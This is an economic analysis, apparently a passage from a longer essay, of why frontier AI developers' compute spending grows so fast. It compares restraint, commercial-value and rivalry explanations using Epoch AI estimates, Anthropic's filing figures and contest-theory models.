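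The steps also take longer as they get bigger. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre with its own power plant takes two to three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between the decision to invest and the first evidence of whether the investment paid off. At the time of Epoch AI's forecast, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

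Epoch AI acknowledges that the delay could be shorter for several reasons. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Better forecasts of economic returns would let investors commit without waiting for each product. Training runs could also keep growing fivefold for another year or two after growth in total compute slowed, if developers gave training a larger share of that compute.

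The slowdown is hard to see in OpenAI's spending so far. Epoch AI puts the company's 2026 compute spending at $50 billion, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI's capacity forecast implies that growth will slow slightly, from threefold to about 2.5-fold a year.

Stepwise investment fits the record better than the flat-spending formula because it predicts rising budgets. However, it explains only the pace of spending. Investors who commit money one step at a time must still believe that the eventual payoff is worthwhile, and how much they spend in total depends on what each step earns.

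### The cautious developer's bills

The obvious reply to Amodei is that Anthropic's compute spending has grown even faster than OpenAI's. By Josh You's figures in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's spending is now about 90 times its 2023 level.

Some of the commitments also came well before the revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the plan, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply in 2026. Two months after the interview with Patel, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

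Demand soon made the February caution look excessive. Tenfold annual growth would have brought Anthropic's revenue to an annual rate of about $38 billion by the end of July, and Epoch AI cites reports that it had reached $65 billion. Tae Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argues that Anthropic had underestimated the demand for compute and would probably suffer for it. But revenue growth then slowed to 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, after revenue had more than doubled the quarter before. At 45 percent a quarter, revenue would grow 4.4-fold in a year, slightly less than the fivefold growth that Amodei said would bankrupt a company that had planned for tenfold.

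Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the listing documents that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that the figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter. In dollars, compute costs rose by roughly 75% in three months.

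Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. About $448 billion is due before the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue ran at about $68 billion a year. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the company's warning that customers mostly pay by use and that long-term contracts cover little of its revenue. Anthropic has therefore taken on a version of the risk Amodei described, at around a tenth of the scale he ruled out.

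His caution seems to have affected how far Anthropic's spending ran ahead of its revenue, but the spending still multiplied. Caution was unlikely to prevent that while revenue was growing tenfold a year, because he wanted compute to follow expected revenue.

Amodei does expect the build-up to level off. He told Patel that developers would eventually spend about as much on each new model as on the last, and rely on better methods for further progress. This matches the flat budget of the formula, but his reason is different. The industry's compute is growing threefold a year, and he thinks the economy might grow by only 10 to 20 percent even with powerful AI, so at some point there will be no more money to spend.

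## The view that commercial value explains the spending

Sam Altman starts from the same logarithm as Amodei, but he concludes that spending should keep growing. In *Three Observations*, a blog post from February 2025, he makes three claims about the economics of AI:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute.
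2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
3. The socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature".

Altman infers from the third claim that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. The flat budget in the restraint argument follows from the assumption that every doubling of compute is worth the same number of dollars, whereas Altman assumes that each doubling is worth more than the last.

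### When value grows exponentially with capability

Suppose capability is log₂ C, so that each doubling of compute adds one step, and each step multiplies the value of the developer's output by a constant m. Then value is

V = A × m^(log₂ C) = A × C^β, with β = log₂ m

where A is a constant. The exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves a power law in compute. The exponent β is the value elasticity, the percentage by which the value of a developer's output rises when its compute rises by one percent. If a doubling of compute makes the output 68 percent more valuable, β is 0.75. If it makes the output twice as valuable, β is 1.

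With compute at p dollars a unit, the developer's net benefit is AC^β − pC. As long as β is below 1, each further unit is worth less than the one before, and it stops being worth its price at

C = (Aβ / p)^(1/(1−β))

Cheaper chips raise total spending here, whereas they left it unchanged under logarithmic value. If chips get 1.49 times cheaper each year and A stays constant, the optimal compute purchase grows by a factor of 1.49^(1/(1−β)) a year. With β at 0.75, the exponent is 4 and compute grows 4.9-fold a year, almost exactly the fivefold growth on record. Spending grows 3.3-fold, close to the 3.5-fold rise in training costs. The calculation does not assume that developers have rivals or an insatiable appetite for compute.

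Better methods now increase the best purchase too. If they make each unit of compute three times as effective every year, they multiply the value of a given purchase by 3^β, and the best purchase grows by a factor of (1.49 × 3^β)^(1/(1−β)) a year. Fivefold annual growth then requires a β of only about 0.45.

| Value elasticity β | Extra value from a doubling | Yearly growth in compute, cheaper chips only | Yearly growth in compute, cheaper chips and better methods |
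|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% | 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.45 | 37% | 2.1-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 0.60 | 52% | 2.7-fold | 14-fold |
| 0.75 | 68% | 4.9-fold | 133-fold |

The last column shows that almost any growth rate corresponds to some elasticity β between 0 and 1. Finding a β that fits the record therefore gives little support to the commercial explanation, which needs evidence about β from a source other than the spending.

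If β is 1, every unit of compute is worth the same amount, A, so a developer should buy nothing if A is below the price and everything it can get if A is above it. If β is greater than 1, value grows faster than cost. With a β of 1.2, for example, doubling compute doubles the cost but multiplies the value by 2.3. A small developer loses money, but a large enough one makes more money the more compute it buys. Only finance or the supply of chips limits how much it should buy, and a sensible plan could include years of losses while the developer grows.

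Altman's third claim, that value grows super-exponentially, goes further than the power law. Exponential growth multiplies value by the same factor at every step, whereas in super-exponential growth the factor itself increases, so β rises with compute and may eventually pass 1. His post supports this with an example but no figures. He imagines a software agent that, with a lot of supervision, can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience could do on tasks of up to a couple of days. Then he imagines a million of them, and others like them in every field of knowledge work. A modest gain in capability could be worth a great deal if it means people can start handing an agent whole tasks.

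However, OpenAI's revenue differs from the value its models create for society. Altman suggests that AI may turn out like the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people rarely think about transistor companies. If a developer keeps a constant share of the value it creates, A is smaller for the developer than for society, and β is the same. If its share shrinks as models improve, β is lower for the developer.

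When the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold, revenue from that level does not fall only if people use at least ten times as much of it. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, expects usage to rise sharply, because cheaper AI lets a company review every contract or prepare tailored analysis for every customer. A developer whose product loses nine tenths of its price in a year also has a strong reason to train a new model.

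### OpenAI's compute and revenue

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Its annualized revenue over the same years was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion. Compute grew 9.5-fold and revenue tenfold, which gives an elasticity of

ln 10 / ln 9.5 ≈ 1.02

There are several reasons to doubt that this is the effect of compute on revenue. If it were, OpenAI would be right at the point where the best amount of compute to buy has no limit.

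Most of that capacity may be used to serve customers. A hotel chain that triples its rooms every year and fills them will triple its revenue, an elasticity of 1, even if the rooms never improve. OpenAI could likewise get an elasticity of 1 by running more copies of the same model for more people. That would be a good reason to buy inference compute, but it would not be evidence of the value of a larger training run.

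Revenue also pays for compute, as OpenAI acknowledges. A company that always spent half its revenue on compute would show an elasticity of 1 whatever the true β was. OpenAI believes that more compute in these years would have brought faster adoption and more revenue. That is plausible for a company short of capacity, but the three annual figures can't confirm it.

Using gigawatts is also a problem, because they measure electric power and newer chips do more computing per watt. If chips did 50% more computing per watt by the end of the period, OpenAI's computing power grew about 14-fold, and the elasticity falls to 0.87.

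### Does value outpace capability?

A better test of Altman's third claim is to compare revenue with capability. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily since reasoning models arrived. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which removes the effect of customers moving between the two. Their combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. By late August 2026 it had grown another 3.5-fold, from $30 billion a year to $105 billion, a pace of more than sixfold a year. Revenue thus grew by increasingly large multiples while capability rose steadily, as it would if value grew super-exponentially with capability.

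Much of the revenue growth came in bursts. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, after coding agents improved enough that many more people found them useful. You and Bye connect that change with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. This pattern fits Altman's example of the software agent quite well.

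It also fits a less favorable explanation, in which each threshold sets off a single, temporary burst of adoption. OpenAI's growth slowed to threefold in the year after its first burst, and You and Bye don't know how many more thresholds remain. They distinguish progress, which makes models more useful, from diffusion, in which more people adopt existing models. If models stopped improving, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while, so some of the value attributed to this year's extra capability actually comes from last year's models.

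Frontier AI revenue can't keep tripling every year for long. You and Bye calculate that at this rate it would match the present size of the world economy in about six years. They offer the calculation to illustrate the current pace, not as a forecast.

### What the accounts show

Anthropic's listing documents are the clearest evidence of whether customers pay for the compute. The first-quarter amounts in the table are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter amounts. The half-year compute bill is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

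| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 71% | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | 11% |

Between the first and second quarters, revenue grew 2.5-fold while compute spending grew 1.7-fold, for an apparent elasticity of about 1.8. Between the second and third quarters, the apparent elasticity was less than 0.7. The true β can't have changed that much in three months. Part of the drop reflects prices, because Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term contracts, which Dina reports from the filing cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Part of it probably reflects competition, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the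 slower growth largely to a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to others.

Anthropic's headline net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is misleading because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for notes that rose in value with the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The operating loss was $693 million. The adjusted margins in the table are higher because they exclude share-based pay, which is a real cost to the company's owners.

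Anthropic's customers covered its costs in cash terms in the first half of 2026, when its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash. Its operations had used $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion of it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. These figures are strong evidence for the commercial explanation, at least for the compute Anthropic has already used.

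Commitments to future compute, by contrast, are based on a belief about future demand. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and 70 percent of that amount can't be cancelled.

OpenAI already depends on such a belief. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, they show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. By August 2026 OpenAI's revenue had passed $40 billion a year, still less than the $50 billion Epoch AI expects it to spend on compute in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was then about $65 billion a year, and its compute spending in the third quarter was at an annual rate of about $40 billion. A company that spends more on compute than another therefore doesn't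 necessarily bring in more revenue.

The accounts also allow a rough check on β. A developer maximizes profit when its compute bill pC equals βV, so it should spend a fraction β of its output's value on compute. Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026. A β of 0.55 implies that total compute spending should grow 1.6-fold a year from cheaper chips alone, or about sixfold if better methods count in full. Anthropic's actual growth of about fourfold is within that range, but the range is wide. A fast-growing developer also pays for research well before the revenue arrives, which pushes its share above the true β. Finally, the calculation assumes that Anthropic maximizes profit, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit.

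If β is at or above 1, the willingness of lenders should matter more than the value of the next unit. Lenders have been willing so far, with protection against losses. Epoch AI describes a $34.5 billion loan package that pays for Google-designed chips for Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, will cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The other $4.5 billion of the package is unprotected, is repaid last, and pays 8.5 percent. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Still, the lenders in this deal are relying mostly on Broadcom, which earns money from every chip Anthropic takes.

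### Train once, deploy many

One reason to expect a high β is that a developer pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. A person's education improves only that person's work, but a larger training run improves every copy. Epoch AI turns this into a formula with two assumptions about T, the training compute, and I, the inference compute:

- With the same model, twice the inference compute gives twice the output, because twice as many copies are at work.
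- A developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. With x times less training compute, it can keep output the same by using x^c times more inference compute, for instance by letting the model reason longer or by picking the best of many attempts.

By the second assumption, a developer could cut training compute all the way to one unit and make up for it by multiplying inference compute by T^c. By the first, output is proportional to inference compute. Together they give

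output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work puts c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer that doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output, because it runs twice as many copies and each is twice as productive. The elasticity of output with respect to total compute is then 1 + c, or about 2.

This is compatible with logarithmic returns. If a tenfold increase in either training or inference compute adds the same number of points to a benchmark score, then one can substitute for the other, and c is 1. The score rises only logarithmically with training compute, but the amount of work a fixed stock of chips can do at a given standard rises in proportion to it.

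Epoch AI recognizes that the trade can't go on forever. Known techniques usually work over only a few orders of magnitude. The argument still holds under that limit, because a developer that expands training and inference together can keep the ratio between them within bounds. But increasing returns on a given task would last for only some number of doublings, because beyond some amount of training a model gets no better at the task, and no method can produce a token with less than about one operation.

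Revenue is also not the same as output. The formula assumes stable prices, but a developer that produces four times as much will probably have to charge less. Suppose that a one percent cut in price raises the quantity people buy by ε percent. Revenue then grows with output to the power 1 − 1/ε, and with c at 1 the value elasticity is

β = 2 × (1 − 1/ε)

For β to reach 1, ε has to be 2, so halving the price would have to quadruple usage. A β of 0.75 needs an ε of 1.6. If ε is 1 or less, extra output adds nothing to revenue. The case for unlimited spending thus depends as much on Altman's second observation, that lower prices lead to "much more use", as on his third, but he doesn't quantify the increase in use.

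### GATE's $25 trillion

GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, applies similar logic to the whole economy. Compute goes into training, which extends the set of tasks AI can perform, and into running AI on those tasks. Automation raises output, and part of that output pays for more compute. The model also makes it costly to build up compute and capital too quickly, so investing everything at once isn't the best plan (*GATE*, 2025).

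Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for their Stargate data centres. If this estimate is right, it is puzzling that developers spend so little.

Epoch AI doubts the figure and notes that the model doesn't explicitly represent the lead times of data centres and chip factories. No single model can include every bottleneck, and Epoch AI is wary of adding bottlenecks until the answer looks reasonable, since that would build the desired outcome into the model. Epoch AI concluded that the world could be underinvesting by more than it had thought.

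The optimum in GATE is also the level of spending that is best for the economy as a whole, including the benefits that a developer passes on to its customers. A private company doesn't keep those benefits, so it could reasonably spend far less. GATE is therefore better evidence that AI might be worth a lot than that this value explains developers' spending.

### Profit-optimal training

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask what a single profit-seeking developer would do, and their results leave much less room for today's growth. Their developer chooses the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of tokens t it sells. The model's quality depends on whichever of the first two is scarcer:

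q = min(a × N^0.3, b × D^0.3)

where a and b measure how efficiently the developer's methods use parameters and data. Each potential customer needs a certain minimum quality before the model is any use. Better models attract more customers, so the developer can charge more per token, although the price falls as it sells more. If E is the number of operations a dollar buys, the developer pays 6ND/E for training and 2Nt/E for serving.

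The outcome then depends on how many new customers each further increase in quality attracts, which Hao and Merrill describe with a parameter γ. At γ = −1, every equal step in quality attracts the same number of new customers, and the price people will pay rises linearly with quality. At γ = 0, the price rises with the logarithm of quality, and at higher values it levels off sooner. They rule out values below −1, where demand would rise ever faster.

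They then insert growth rates from Epoch AI: 1.37-fold a year for computing per dollar and threefold for methods. At these rates, training compute can grow at most 7.59-fold a year if γ = −1 and 4.11-fold if γ = 0. Since it actually grows fivefold a year, they conclude that it is growing too fast under most versions of their model. Fivefold growth pays only if γ is around −0.77 or lower, which means that demand hardly tails off as quality improves. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the limits would fall to 4.66-fold and threefold, and the present pace would be too fast in every version.

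If developers ran out of new text, a larger model alone would not improve quality in this formula. Cheaper chips would then only lower the training bill, and any growth in compute beyond what new data justifies would be wasted.

Two steps in Hao and Merrill's comparison need correcting, and the corrections have opposite effects. Their limits apply to dollars, but the fivefold figure counts operations. Using their chip figure, training spending grows about 3.65-fold a year, which is within even the lower limit.

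The treatment of better methods has a larger effect. Hao and Merrill let the product of a and b triple every year. Because quality rises so slowly with compute, tripling that product is as good as having 3^(1/0.3), or about 39 times, as much compute. Epoch AI's estimate is that better methods are as good as three times as much. With that figure, the most generous case, γ = −1, becomes a power law in which value rises with training compute to the power 0.3. The best amount of training compute then grows by

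(1.37 × 3^0.3)^(1/0.7) ≈ 2.5

a year, half the actual rate. Fivefold growth would need an elasticity of about 0.48, which corresponds to a γ of about −1.6. In other words, what people will pay would have to rise faster than in proportion to quality.

Hao and Merrill call that an unconventional choice, though a reasonable one for someone who thinks better AI could be far more transformative than improvements in other technologies. Altman evidently thinks so, but Hao and Merrill point out that he has a clear agenda as head of OpenAI and that his claim about super-exponential value doesn't seem well defined. They agree that exponentially growing training budgets can be profitable, as long as chips or methods keep improving exponentially and data doesn't run out.

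So a developer that expects only ordinary, diminishing demand would increase its training compute, but more slowly than frontier developers do. Commercial value explains the full pace only if something close to Altman's third claim is true, or if developers and their investors at least believe it is. Revenue in 2025 and 2026 makes the claim more plausible than it was when he wrote it.

Hao and Merrill also assume that the developer is a monopolist, and leave competition to future work. Competition could make a better model worth more to its developer, because the developer could win customers from other companies, or less, because those companies' prices would limit what the developer could charge.

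## The view that rivalry explains the spending

Hao and Merrill's monopolist can wait to train a better model until doing so is profitable. A developer with competitors may lose its customers while it waits, so it might buy compute that a monopolist would not.

Dwarkesh Patel made this point when Dario Amodei asked him what $1 trillion of compute would gain over $300 billion. Patel replied that there would be a gain "if your competitor is buying a trillion." Amodei granted that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also said that Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to what the biggest players were buying, which suggests that developers measure their purchases against one another's.

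### Losing the margin

Patel also argued that if a developer didn't train its next model, it would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. The price a developer can charge depends on how good the alternatives are.

Amodei's example was a model that costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs another $1 billion to serve. The model makes $2 billion, but the company loses money because it is already spending $10 billion on the successor. To see how much rivals add to that spending, suppose the successor will earn $30 billion after serving costs. Without rivals, the developer could keep earning $3 billion from the old model, so the successor is worth an extra $27 billion. If rivals would soon reduce the old model's earnings to nothing, the successor is worth the full $30 billion. The threat of losing its margin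 therefore raises what the developer would pay for the successor by only a ninth.

The threat from a rival matters far more when the next model is only slightly better. If the successor would earn $4 billion instead of $3 billion, a monopolist would pay at most $1 billion for it, but a developer that would otherwise lose all its revenue to a rival would pay up to $4 billion. This kind of rivalry could therefore keep developers training after improvements had stopped being worth much in themselves. But as long as revenue multiplies every year, developers would have most of their reason to train even without such rivalry.

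Patel concluded that developers can only make money if they keep improving their models forever. Amodei disagreed. He expects three or four developers to survive, as in cloud computing, because a newcomer would have to risk something like $100 billion and match the incumbents' skill, and its entry would reduce the profits that attracted it. He compared this to a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and their total output sets the price. In the simplest version, with straight-line demand and constant costs, a monopolist sets its price halfway between its cost and the most anyone would pay. With three firms, the price is a quarter of the way from cost to that maximum, and their combined profit is still three quarters of the monopolist's. Amodei thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which would protect margins further.

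He added that companies "will compete to push their research budgets up". The Cournot model describes how much profit is left for the firms to compete for, but it doesn't determine how much they will spend competing for it.

### A contest between two developers

Economists study that question with contest models, which also cover lawsuits, lobbying and patent races. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out the standard version. Two developers compete for a prize worth V dollars. One spends x on compute and the other spends y, and both pay the same price for chips. The first developer's chance of winning is

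p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how strongly compute affects the outcome. A developer with twice its rival's compute has odds of 2 to 1 if r is 1, and 4 to 1 if r is 2. One can also read p as market share.

This formula follows from logarithmic returns under one further assumption. Suppose that each doubling of compute adds one step of capability, and that each step of lead over a rival multiplies a developer's odds by m. The odds are then

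m^(log₂(x/y)) = (x/y)^r, with r = log₂ m

The odds depend only on the ratio of the two budgets, so doubling a budget improves them as much for a developer that spends $10 billion as for one that spends $10 million.

The first developer chooses x to maximize pV − x. An additional dollar raises its chance of winning by

dp/dx = r × x^(r−1) × y^r / (x^r + y^r)² = r × p(1 − p) / x

It should keep spending until that dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings:

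r × p(1 − p) × V / x = 1, so x = r × p(1 − p) × V

The second developer faces the same problem, so in equilibrium they spend the same amount and p is one half. Each spends

x = rV/4

and together they spend rV/2. With three developers, each wins a third of the time and spends r × 1/3 × 2/3 × V, or 2rV/9, which brings the total to 2rV/3.

If the prize is $400 billion and r is 1, each of two developers spends $100 billion. The table shows how a developer fares at that and some other levels of spending.

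| Its own spending | Its rival's spending | Chance of winning | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | 50% | $150 billion |
| $91 billion | $50 billion | 65% | $167 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | 50% | $100 billion |
| $50 billion | $100 billion | 33% | $83 billion |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | 67% | $67 billion |

Both developers would be better off spending $50 billion each instead of $100 billion, with the same chances of winning. But each would then gain by raising its own spending to $91 billion. At $100 billion each, neither gains by cutting back alone. Together they spend half the value of the prize on compute that does not change their odds. This is the main argument for the view that developers buy compute because others do.

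The model supports Patel's answer to Amodei, though not quite in the way he put it. With r at 1, if a rival spends $1 trillion, a developer that spends $1 trillion instead of $300 billion raises its chance of winning from 23 to 50 percent. If the rival spends only $300 billion, the same increase raises the developer's chance from 50 to 77 percent. The gain is 27 percentage points in both cases, so the extra $700 billion pays for itself only if the prize is worth more than $2.6 trillion.

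Rivalry raises spending most when developers are evenly matched, and a rival that spends heavily can even discourage spending. If one developer in the table spent $200 billion, the other's best reply would be to spend $83 billion, less than it would spend against an equal rival.

Rivals in a contest of this kind also do not, on average, spend more in total than the prize is worth. *Strategy in Contests* (Konrad, 2007) shows that a stable equilibrium exists only when r is at most n/(n − 1), where n is the number of rivals. This limit is 2 for two developers and 1.5 for three. At the limit, the rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth. Above it, their best plan is to vary their spending unpredictably, and their total may sometimes exceed the value of the prize.

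### What could make the spending grow

In this model, rivalry explains a high but constant level of spending. The equilibrium budget, rV/4, doesn't depend on the price of chips. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute after a year, both developers get that much more compute for the same money, and their odds of winning don't change. The budget grows only if the prize, the number of rivals or r grows.

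The number of rivals can't account for much of the growth in spending. Going from two developers to three raises total spending by a third but lowers each one's budget by 11 percent. Even a very large number of rivals would spend only rV in total, twice what two would spend. A higher exponent can't account for much either. If r rose from 0.5 to 2 in a contest between two developers, spending would quadruple, which is a little over a year's growth at the actual rate of 3.5-fold a year. The remaining explanation is a larger prize, which would have to grow to 43 times its size in three years to account for the growth on its own.

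The prize that developers compete for may well have grown about as fast as their spending. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown at a similar rate, and expectations of later revenue presumably rose with it. If so, the growth in spending comes from growth in commercial value, and rivalry determines what fraction of that value the developers spend on trying to beat each other.

Rivalry and value can also reinforce each other. Corchón considers contests in which the prize grows with the contestants' total effort. Suppose that r is 1 and each dollar anyone spends on compute adds k dollars to a prize that starts at V₀. Each of two developers then spends

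V₀ / (4(1 − k))

When k is 0.5, developers spend twice as much as they do when the prize is fixed. They spend ten times as much when k is 0.9 and twenty times as much when it is 0.95. A lone developer that already had the prize would never spend a dollar to get 90 cents back, but a developer competing for the prize will, because the return reduces the net cost of competing to 10 cents per dollar spent. A modest increase in what compute earns could therefore cause a large increase in spending that neither rivalry nor commercial value would produce alone.

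A first-mover advantage would also enlarge the prize, because winning this year would improve a developer's chances in every later contest. Such an advantage is plausible in AI because the leading developer can use more of the best models to speed up its own research. Suppose developers once thought there was a 1 percent chance that the first to automate AI research would win everything afterwards, and now think the chance is 50 percent. If that outcome accounts for most of the prize's value, their spending should rise up to fiftyfold. That would explain about three years of growth at the actual rate, but an increase of that size couldn't be repeated, because a probability can't go above 100 percent.

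Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race of this type. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable, and the prize tends to go to the first to build AI that is better than human scientists in every field. Faster progress raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every developer's stake. In Gan's calibration, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to that final stage. They would take 69 months at the pace that was best for them jointly. They hurry partly because they are impatient and partly because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. In the model, these two motives are much too weak to produce the 18-month race, so most of the incentive has to come from competition for the prize.

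Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their compute into research. The calibration therefore shows how strong the rivalry would have to be to produce a race at that speed, but it does not independently measure how strong the rivalry is. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the model is more relevant to how developers divide their chips between uses than to how many they buy.

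Looser finance could make spending grow even if the prize stays constant. A developer that would like to spend rV/4 but can raise only a tenth of that will spend what it can raise, and its budget will grow as lenders and shareholders become more willing to fund it. This may be happening at the largest companies, which used to pay for data centres out of their earnings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, which was 121 percent of the cash its operations generated, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). By the end of June its long-term debt had reached about $98 billion, more than four times what it was a year earlier (Shontell, 2026, *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*). Meta's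 capital spending rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion in a year, and its free cash flow fell to negative $2.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

Capital spending is only loose evidence about frontier training, though, and lenders might be responding to the value of AI rather than to rivalry. They also may not be willing to lend much more. *Shortage of Capital* (The Transcript, 2026) describes a tug of war between AI spending and higher interest rates, and quotes Ted Pick, Morgan Stanley's chief executive, who doubted that capital spending would necessarily accelerate from about $1 trillion.

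### What executives say about underinvesting

On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, an analyst asked whether the cloud companies were about to overbuild. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, answered that for his company "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (*2024 Q2 earnings transcript*, 2024). He said that Alphabet could use surplus infrastructure elsewhere in its business, while failing to invest enough "to be at the front" would have much more significant downsides.

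Only Pichai's remark about being at the front concerns rivals, and rivalry alone doesn't justify his conclusion. In the example with a $400 billion prize, a developer that spends half the best amount is $17 billion worse off, while one that spends twice the best amount is $33 billion worse off. Overinvesting is the costlier mistake there, as it was under logarithmic returns without a rival. But if the developer could recover half the cost of its surplus $100 billion of compute by reusing the chips, overspending would leave it $17 billion better off than spending the best amount. Pichai's conclusion thus depends heavily on his first reason, the ability to reuse chips, which applies to Alphabet much better than to a company that only makes AI models.

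Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar comparison in the Access podcast interview *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (2025). He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk, because it could leave a company poorly positioned if superintelligence came early. Meta had by then committed at least $600 billion through 2028 to data centres and other US operations, according to Fortune (2025). Zuckerberg also said that many companies borrowed too much and failed during the railroad and internet booms, even though what they built proved valuable.

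Amodei has named rivalry as a cause of the spending. On December 3, 2025, he said that competition between companies, and with authoritarian adversaries, created "a lot of pressure to push things". Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* includes this remark, and the more recent remarks it collects are mostly about demand. Sam Altman said on September 1, 2026, that OpenAI would be able to use all the compute it planned to build "very profitably", and that he was more worried about other companies' plans.

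Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, defended investing ahead of demand on October 12, 2026. "By the time you need it, it's too late," she said (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). She also said Alphabet would spend "significantly more" in 2027, because the build-out was still early compared with the economic value Alphabet expects from AI. Her argument would apply even to a monopolist if construction took a long time.

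Executives who need money from shareholders have good reason to talk about demand, because spending billions to keep up with competitors is harder to justify. But shareholders also care how a company ranks against its competitors. The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* reports that analysts on Alphabet's July 2026 call asked whether the company had lost the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic. Pichai conceded that Google was behind in coding, and Alphabet again raised its planned capital spending for the year. Investors can therefore push a developer to keep up with rivals, even if its managers think only about customers.

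### Whether laggards can copy the leaders

If competitors can copy a leading model cheaply, developers have less reason to spend heavily on getting ahead. Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, argues that cheap Chinese models with freely available weights could turn language models into a commodity, and that the most likely long-term result of the American build-out is massive capital destruction. Shontell put this to Porat, who pointed out that Alphabet was short of capacity.

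Quick copying doesn't necessarily reduce spending in a contest, however. Suppose that a lead is worth $400 billion a year and lasts six months before others catch up. Each round then has a prize of $200 billion, and with r at 1 two developers each spend $50 billion per round. With two rounds a year, each still spends $100 billion a year. Patel's developer that loses its margins after two months would have to compete six times a year. Spending falls if laggards can catch up without buying much compute, because r is then low, or if copies push down prices so far that the leader earns little while ahead.

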